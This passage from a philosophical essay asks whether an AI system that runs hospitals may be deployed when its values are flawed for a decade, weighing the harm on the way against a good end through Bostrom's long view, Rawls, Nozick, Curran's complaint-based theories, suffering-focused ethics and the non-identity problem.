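The harm falls to 2b after 10 years and to b after 20, so people should wait 20 years. If the system took one action a year from the start, its first 20 years would bring 20b of benefit and about 43b of harm, a net loss of 23b. Its total benefit would exceed its total harm only after about 57 years, and even then people would have been better off by 23b if they had waited.

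Waiting means that nobody receives the benefit b for 20 years. The calculation already includes that loss, but only by subtracting help to some people from harm to others, which some moral theories forbid. The loss can also be very large. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that disease, ageing and other causes kill 170,000 people a day, many of whom advanced AI might save. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. The patient may gain by waiting for a more skilful surgeon, but could die in the meantime.

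Bostrom, a philosopher, considers only the interests of people who already exist. He assumes that a successful launch would cut their yearly risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives an average of about 1,400 more years of life, and that a failed launch would kill everyone. In his model, the longest waits come when safety improves at a moderate to slow pace. Waits are shorter when safety improves very fast, because a short delay is enough, or when it hardly improves, because waiting adds little safety.

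To illustrate with similar assumptions, suppose that people now have a 2.5% chance of dying each year, and that a launch today would have a 50% chance of killing everyone. If the launch risk halves every year, launching after about 4 years gives people now alive the longest life expectancy. If it halves every 10 years, the best wait is nearly 10 years. If it takes 100 years to halve, launching immediately is best for them, because most of them would die before the risk fell much.

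Bostrom often favours moving quickly towards the capability and then pausing briefly before full deployment. In a note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he cautions that an overall judgement would have to include other important factors, such as the interests of future generations. He recalls his earlier finding that if their lives count too, even very long delays can be worthwhile in theory, provided that they make human extinction less likely. As in the two-path example, a temporary loss is weighed against a lasting difference. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

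The waiting calculation also assumes that the system's values improve while nobody uses it. They may if the improvement comes from argument or from research on other systems, but people discover some mistakes only by seeing the results. If the harm per action halves only with every 10 years of use, then after 20 years of waiting it is still 4b, and people who follow the rule will never start. If they started at once, the harm would exceed the benefit by 23b over the first 20 years, but the total benefit would overtake the total harm after 57 years, and they would gain nearly b a year from then on.

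Learning by acting is safe only if people can recover from what they try. Boone and Tuynman's learning algorithm chooses at random among the available actions, including the worst, and they measure its success by whether it ends up recommending the right policy, not by how much reward it loses along the way. They can disregard those losses partly because they assume the agent can always get from any state to any other. In a world where some mistakes lead to lock-in, an agent that tried everything would eventually make one of them.

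A small trial can reduce the harm done while the error is being corrected. If the error shrinks with time in use, however few patients are involved, a hospital that runs the system on a hundredth of its patients learns just as fast and loses 0.23b over the first 20 years instead of 23b. If the error instead shrinks with the number of cases the doctors review, the trial takes a hundred times as long to correct it and does just as much harm along the way. Even then, the nurses and relatives have more time to object before the harm grows large, and the board can still give up the system.

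## Whether a good end can make up for harm on the way

When the hospital board weighs a system's benefits against its harms, it subtracts some patients' pain from other patients' relief. Comparing paths A and B involved the same subtraction between whole generations. Some philosophers think we should decide this way, and others think such sums leave out what matters most.

Suppose a company can deploy an AI system to run most of the world's hospitals. The system is certain to reach good values after ten years. Until then, it will leave a million people in severe pain that doctors could have relieved. After that, everyone will have a much better life than people would have had without the system, and nothing else could bring this about. Should the company deploy it?

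### The long view

The best argument for deploying the system starts from the size of the future. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorts dangers by how many people they threaten and whether those people could recover. An existential risk would wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. History's disasters, including both world wars and the black plague, did not do either. Bostrom writes that for humankind as a whole, even the worst of them are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life" and have not significantly affected the total amount of human suffering or happiness.

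Bostrom's claim about total suffering is roughly right as arithmetic for any one disaster. Even by the highest estimate Meng and colleagues cite, the Great Leap famine killed about one in 2,600 of all the people who have ever lived. But Bostrom counts only human suffering. If animals count too, farming causes too much suffering to be called a ripple. In a later version of the passage, published by the think tank IEET, Bostrom keeps the comparison to ripples but leaves out the claim about total suffering.

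The argument is stronger when applied to the future, as Bostrom did in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He supposes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains 10¹³ stars and that about 10¹⁰ people could live around each, which makes 10²³ people alive at once. Every second of delay in settling those stars therefore loses more than ten trillion potential lives.

A million people in pain for ten years makes ten million years of pain. In the settled supercluster Bostrom describes, people would together live ten million good years in about three billionths of a second. Even if a year of severe pain is a million times as bad as a good year is good, the good years would make up for the pain in three thousandths of a second.

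This reasoning requires that a life count equally no matter how many others there are or how late it is lived. Bostrom thinks one can relax both conditions somewhat without changing the conclusion. He also assumes that future people would have lives worth living. The exact numbers matter little if the future is long enough.

However, a great future does not make the harm any smaller. If the company had a second design that would lead to the same future just as soon without hurting anyone, the only difference between the two would be the ten million years of pain caused by the first. Someone who takes the long view would then have to reject the first design as firmly as anyone else.

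Bostrom himself says that a disaster isn't acceptable just because humanity can recover from it. His example is a Nazi-style Reich that lasts a decade, which is also how long the company's mistake lasts. He writes that it would be extremely horrible, even though humanity could eventually recover. Persecuted groups might never recover. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, notes that the enslavement of much of the world would not count as existential in Bostrom's scheme. He could reply that the scheme sorts disasters by their effect on humanity's future and was never meant to cover everything that makes them bad. That is fair, but a reader who cares only about the existential category will overlook many victims.

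The long view protects the million much less if sparing them takes time. For each person spared, one second of delay would lose more than ten million potential lives. Bostrom still thinks safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so lowering existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. But in the company's case the good end is certain, so there is no such risk to reduce. Someone who accepted all of Bostrom's premises would have to deploy the system today, even if another month of work would spare the whole million.

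### Separate lives

People often accept some pain to avoid worse pain later, as when they let a dentist drill a tooth. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls rejects the idea that a society may likewise accept the suffering of some of its members for a greater good overall. The dentist's patient both feels the pain and keeps the tooth, but in a society one person may suffer while another benefits. Robert Nozick makes the same objection in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), arguing that there is no social being that undergoes a sacrifice for its own good, only individual people, each with one life.

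In the company's case, a million patients bear the pain, and most of the benefit goes to people who are not yet born. The objection is weaker for any of the million who may live long enough to benefit too. A patient who suffers for ten years and then has sixty excellent ones might decide the pain was worth it, as people do with dental work. Patients who die before the ten years are over get none of the good years that could make up for their pain.

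The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* sets out a good reply for defenders of adding up welfare. Without believing in a social being, they can start from the principle that it is rational to reduce suffering wherever it occurs, and treat the visit to the dentist as a special case involving only one person. Rawls and Nozick then need to show that balancing harms against benefits makes sense only within a single life.

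The people who would suffer if the company did *not* deploy the system are separate individuals too. Each of them also has only one life, and sparing the million would not comfort them. So the fact that people are separate does not by itself determine whose loss should count for more.

One way to settle the question is to ask, as Rawls does, what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know what place they would have in it. He argues that they would not agree to worse lives for some merely to give others a greater sum of advantages, because each wants to protect their own basic interests. They would accept inequalities that also benefit the worst off. Rawls holds that even the welfare of a whole society can't override the claims of justice. If we apply his principles to the company, it may deploy the system only if the million also end up better off than the worst-off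 people would have been without the system.

One objection is that people who didn't know their place in history would gladly take the risk, since they would almost certainly be among the 10²³ others and not the million. But Rawls thinks that people would refuse to stake their basic rights on a favourable total. This may seem overcautious when the odds are so good, but they are good only because there are so many other people, which doesn't help the million.

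### Comparing people one at a time

Emma Curran's *Longtermism and aggregation* (2025) gives an example that makes many people doubt that harms always add up. A driverless train is about to run over an unconscious man. A bystander can stop it by pulling a lever, which will make the passengers late. It seems that she must pull the lever however many passengers there are, even if the inconvenience to a large enough crowd would add up to more harm than one death.

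Curran discusses theories that explain this by comparing people's complaints. Someone has a complaint against a decision if another choice would have left them better off, and the complaint is stronger the more they stand to lose. The strictest theories never add complaints together, so the man is compared with each passenger in turn, and his complaint is always stronger. More moderate theories allow people to add up complaints of similar seriousness. On these theories, saving ten people from paralysis in all four limbs might outweigh saving one from death, but sparing any number of passengers a late train could not.

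She uses this to criticise longtermism, the view that we should give great priority to improving the far future. In her main example, a philanthropist called Arthur can pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients. Or he can pay for AI security research that halves a one-in-a-million risk of a catastrophe that would kill all 100 million people in a country. The research saves 50 lives on average. Curran argues that theories of this kind require Arthur to treat the patients, because each of them will die without his help, whereas each of the 100 million can complain only that he didn't halve a one-in-a-million risk to them.

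She tests this with a man who sees a child choking on the other side of a fairly dangerous road. It would be wrong of him to stay where he is for fear of being hit by a car, so a tiny risk of death can't compete with a near-certain one. It would be different if Arthur could expect somebody to die without the research. But the catastrophe will kill either everyone or no one, and almost certainly no one, so he can't tell the ten patients that he let them die to save fifty others.

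Curran's argument depends on the claim that there is little anyone can do to change the far future with confidence. She notes that it does not apply to actions that are very likely to bring benefits, such as leaving money in trust. It therefore doesn't apply to the company either, if the good end is certain.

The answer then depends on how much each later person gains. If the system spares later patients pain as severe and long-lasting as the million suffer, their complaints are equally strong, and even a strict theory can let the company help the larger number. If it only spares each of them the common cold, no number of them can outweigh one patient in severe pain. Curran similarly argues in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* that bringing progress forward by five years might do a lot of good in total but very little for any one person.

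It also matters whether anyone can tell beforehand who will be harmed. If the system is equally likely to fail any of the world's 8 billion people, each has a 1 in 8,000 chance of ten years of pain, which averages about eleven hours per person. If each of them expects to gain more than that, the deployment is in everyone's interest beforehand. But a million people will still suffer, and afterwards each of them can say that the company caused them ten years of pain. Curran calls the first view *ex ante* and the second *ex post*, and thinks that both capture something important. In practice the *ex ante* view may be no help to the company, because nearly all of the risk would fall on patients who cannot report their pain, and everyone knows beforehand that these are infants and people with dementia.

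The best objection to Curran's argument is that it seems to rule out sensible precautions. In her example, a volcano has a 0.05% chance of killing all 10 million people in a city, and the money that would protect them could instead save one patient. Protecting the city saves 5,000 lives on average, yet the strict theory implies that the money should go to the patient. Curran agrees that this is hard to accept. She replies that a government that takes many such precautions can be nearly certain that one of them will save lives, so the programme can be justified even if no single precaution can. But she admits that this doesn't help when a programme is only fairly likely to save anyone. She suspects that no moral theory can consistently support saving the man on the track and also allow people to work on preventing unlikely catastrophes.

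### Suffering that no happiness outweighs

The theories that Curran discusses give weight to whoever has most to lose. Suffering-focused views prioritize reducing suffering over creating happiness. On the strongest versions, no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering. The philosopher Karl Popper wrote in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that pleasure cannot outweigh pain, especially when the pleasure is one person's and the pain is another's.

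If Popper is right, the joys of Bostrom's 10²³ people give the company no reason to deploy its system. But a good end can also prevent suffering. Suppose that without the system, hospitals would always have 200,000 patients in equally severe pain, and that the system will relieve all of them once its values are good. After another 50 years, it would have prevented as much pain as it had caused. Someone who cares only about suffering could therefore support the deployment.

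Critics reply that these views condemn too much. Almost any child may one day suffer terribly, so it would be hard to justify having children, and harder still to justify a vast future. If only one in a billion of Bostrom's people were in extreme pain at a given time, that would be 10¹⁴ people, a hundred million times as many as the company's victims, while a future with no one in it would have none. R. N. Smart made this objection in 1958 with the example of a ruler who could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Smart argued that the ruler would have a duty to do so if minimising suffering were all that mattered.

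Defenders can answer that killing everyone would violate people's rights, or that people should cooperate with others who want a future. These are good reasons not to destroy the world, but they come from outside the view. It is also hard to say where extreme suffering begins. If there is a sharp line, enough happiness can make up for a pain just below it, but no amount can make up for one just above it, even though the person in pain would barely notice the difference.

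A more moderate version, which gives suffering extra weight but still lets happiness outweigh it, avoids the worst of these problems. But in the earlier calculation, pain already counted a million times as much as happiness, and the supercluster still made up for it almost at once. Anyone who wants to protect the million from a future of that size needs either a limit on what happiness can outweigh or a different kind of objection.

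### Harm one chooses and harm one inherits

People alive today inherited a history that includes slavery, but none of them chose it. They can ask whether the abolition of slavery makes up for what came before without having to defend a decision of their own. The company, however, knows that its system will hurt a million people and can still decide not to deploy it. The accumulated harm might be the same in both cases, but the company would be responsible for the harm it chose to do.

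Nozick thought of rights as limits on what anyone may do, whatever the goal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, under his theory it is wrong to kill one innocent person even if that is the only way to stop someone else from killing three. Three killings would violate more rights than one, but each person must respect the rights of the people they themselves deal with. On this view, if patients have a right against the company causing them severe pain, the company may not cause it even to prevent others from committing more wrongs of the same kind.

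People can waive their rights, as boxers do when they agree to a fight. Adult patients who understood the danger could therefore volunteer for the system's first ten years, but infants and people with advanced dementia could not.

Nozick also allows people to cross some of these boundaries without consent if they fully compensate those affected. He thinks full compensation is often impossible, most obviously when the victim is dead. The company could perhaps compensate a patient for a cancelled appointment, but it is hard to imagine what would leave someone no worse off after ten years of severe pain.

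The company might reply that it does not want anyone to suffer, and many people think it is worse to use someone's suffering as a means than to cause it as a side effect. But whether the company is using suffering as a means depends on how the system corrects itself. If the system learns only because patients suffer and their relatives protest, the patients' pain is part of the method, whereas it plays no part in the correction if the system reconsiders because of new arguments.

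The most serious reply is that refusing to deploy is also a choice. If the company keeps its system switched off, people will suffer who would otherwise have been helped, and the company can foresee this just as clearly. Nozick left open whether rights might give way when respecting them would lead to "catastrophic moral horror", and missing out on the good values forever might qualify. However, almost anyone with an ambitious project can claim that it will lead to a great future, so a rule with an exception for great futures would forbid very little.

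In reality, if a company knew that its system would ignore some patients' pain for ten years, it would know what was wrong with the system and could probably prevent much of the harm, for example by leaving decisions about infants to doctors.

### People who owe their existence to the harm

If a system ran most of the world's hospitals, it would affect who recovers, who moves to another town, who meets whom and when people conceive children. A couple who conceive a month later will have a different child, from a different egg and sperm. After enough generations, probably nobody alive would have existed if the company had not deployed the system.

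This leads to the non-identity problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made well known. Suppose a woman born two centuries after the deployment has a life worth living. She can't say the deployment made her worse off, because without it she would never have lived. Even if the company left her a damaged world, it is hard to say what complaint she has.

But she also can't say that the deployment made her *better* off than she would otherwise have been. Bostrom writes that, for people who think our obligations are to particular persons, changes in which people will exist provide no general moral reason for action. On this view, the gains of later generations give the company no reason to deploy its system, and it must justify the million's pain by the benefits to people who would exist either way. The non-identity problem is therefore at least as much a problem for the case for deployment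 as for the case against it. It makes no difference to someone who simply adds up welfare, whoever has it.

The problem affects some of the million. Most of them are alive when the company makes its decision, so their complaint is straightforward. But an infant born in the sixth year may exist only because the system changed how her parents met. If her life is worth living despite the pain, the deployment did not make her worse off overall. Yet it would be strange to conclude that the company did her no wrong. One answer is that the system violated her right to have her pain treated, even though she is glad to be alive. Another is that it is worse to bring about a world in which some children suffer than one in which the same number of different children do not.

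Later people may also find it hard to regret the events that led to their existence. A woman in the good future can condemn the company's decision and wish that its victims had been spared. But she can't sincerely wish that the company had never deployed its system without also wishing that she and everyone she loves had never lived. Many people today are in the same position regarding slavery and past wars.

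She can still judge that the decision was wrong without wishing to undo it. Someone whose parents met as refugees can be glad to exist and also think the war should never have happened. The gratitude of later generations is poor evidence that the company decided well, because whatever it had decided, the people born later would probably have been glad to exist.

### Apology, reparation and remembrance

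Once the system has good values, it will presumably want to make amends, and the company may too. Some of what they do can reduce the harm still to come. Suppose each victim suffers 10 units of harm a year for ten years, then 1 unit a year for another 30 years from lasting injuries. If treatment halves the later harm, the total for each victim falls from 130 units to 115. The first 100 units remain because the victim has already suffered them.

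The company could also give victims something good in return, such as money or better care for the rest of their lives. This would not remove any of the harm, but it would give each victim some benefit to weigh against it. That matters because Rawls and Nozick objected to harming one person for another's benefit. If the same person receives both the harm and the benefit, the case is closer to the visit to the dentist, except that the victim never agreed to it. But the compensation has to reach the victims themselves. When Britain ended slavery in its colonies, it compensated the slaveowners but not the people they had enslaved.

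The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that full compensation may make up for a person's loss of welfare but does not counteract the wrong of having used them. If it did, a rich company could treat people however it liked, as long as it paid afterwards.

An apology addresses this wrong. It can sometimes relieve suffering, for instance if nurses had told a patient for years that he was imagining his pain, but mostly it acknowledges that the company had no right to do what it did. The company would have trouble apologising sincerely for a decision it still thinks was right. It could express sorrow, but the patients might reasonably want more.

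Victims who have died cannot receive money or an apology. Their families may have claims of their own, and other people can remember the dead and record what happened to them. Remembrance may prevent later harm if it helps people recognise a similar mistake sooner, but it does not reduce the harm the first mistake caused.

The need to make reparation gives the company another reason to keep good records and set money aside before it starts. The company should not count promised reparation as already paid, especially if many of the victims are old or very ill and may die before they receive it.

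### If the harm is avoidable or the return uncertain

The company's original choice was unusual because the good end was certain and there was no other way to reach it. The table shows what each view recommends in that case and in three variations. In the second column, the company could choose an equally good design that harms nobody. In the third, it can prevent the harm only by waiting ten years. In the last, it must decide whether to deploy with a 70% chance of reaching good values and a 30% chance of locking in mistaken ones.

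| View | Certain return, no other way | Harmless design available | Harm avoidable by waiting | 70% chance of return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add up all welfare (Bostrom) | Deploy | Use the harmless design | Deploy now | Wait if waiting improves the odds even slightly |
| Count only people who exist either way | Deploy if they gain more than the million lose | Use the harmless design | Depends on how many would die while waiting | Deploy only if their expected gains exceed their expected losses |
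| Protect the worst off (Rawls) | Refuse, unless the worst off gain too | Use the harmless design | Wait, unless others would be even worse off | Refuse |
| Rights (Nozick) | Refuse without consent, except perhaps to avert a catastrophe | Use the harmless design | Wait | Refuse without consent |
| Compare complaints one at a time | Deploy if each later person avoids a similar harm | Use the harmless design | Wait, unless delay harms others as badly | Refuse |
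| Add up only similar complaints | As above | Use the harmless design | As above, counting how many are harmed | May deploy if enough people avoid a similar harm |
| Prevent extreme suffering first | Deploy if it prevents more than it causes | Use the harmless design | Wait, unless delay causes more | Deploy only if it prevents more on average |

These are applications of each view to an invented case, and defenders of a view might disagree about the details, but all the views recommend the harmless design when one is available. Someone would have to believe that only the end matters to accept avoidable harm that achieves nothing, and even Bostrom's long view does not imply that belief.

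The views disagree most about waiting. By Bostrom's figures, ten years of delay would mean the loss of about 10²² potential lives, so a view that adds up all welfare favours immediate deployment. Whether those people ever exist depends on the decision, which raises the non-identity problem. Someone who counts only people who will exist either way can leave them out, but must still count today's patients, some of whom would die while the company waited.

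If the return is only probable, the possibility of lock-in can account for most of the expected harm. The potential beneficiaries also have weaker complaints, since each has only a chance of benefiting. Curran gives the example of a programme with a 70% chance of saving lives from a natural disaster, and says that a complaint discounted by 30% is not equivalent to a certain one. The strict theory therefore favours the million. The moderate theory may still allow deployment, because complaints that differ by 30% are similar enough to be added together.

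Uncertainty affects the long view more than any other view. Bostrom estimates that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years, so a ten-year wait is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a good future by more than one in a hundred million. Someone who would sacrifice the million for a certain good end should be willing to wait for almost any improvement in the odds when the end is uncertain. In practice no company can be certain that its system will reach good values, so the best argument for accepting harm on the way is usually an argument for more work before deployment.
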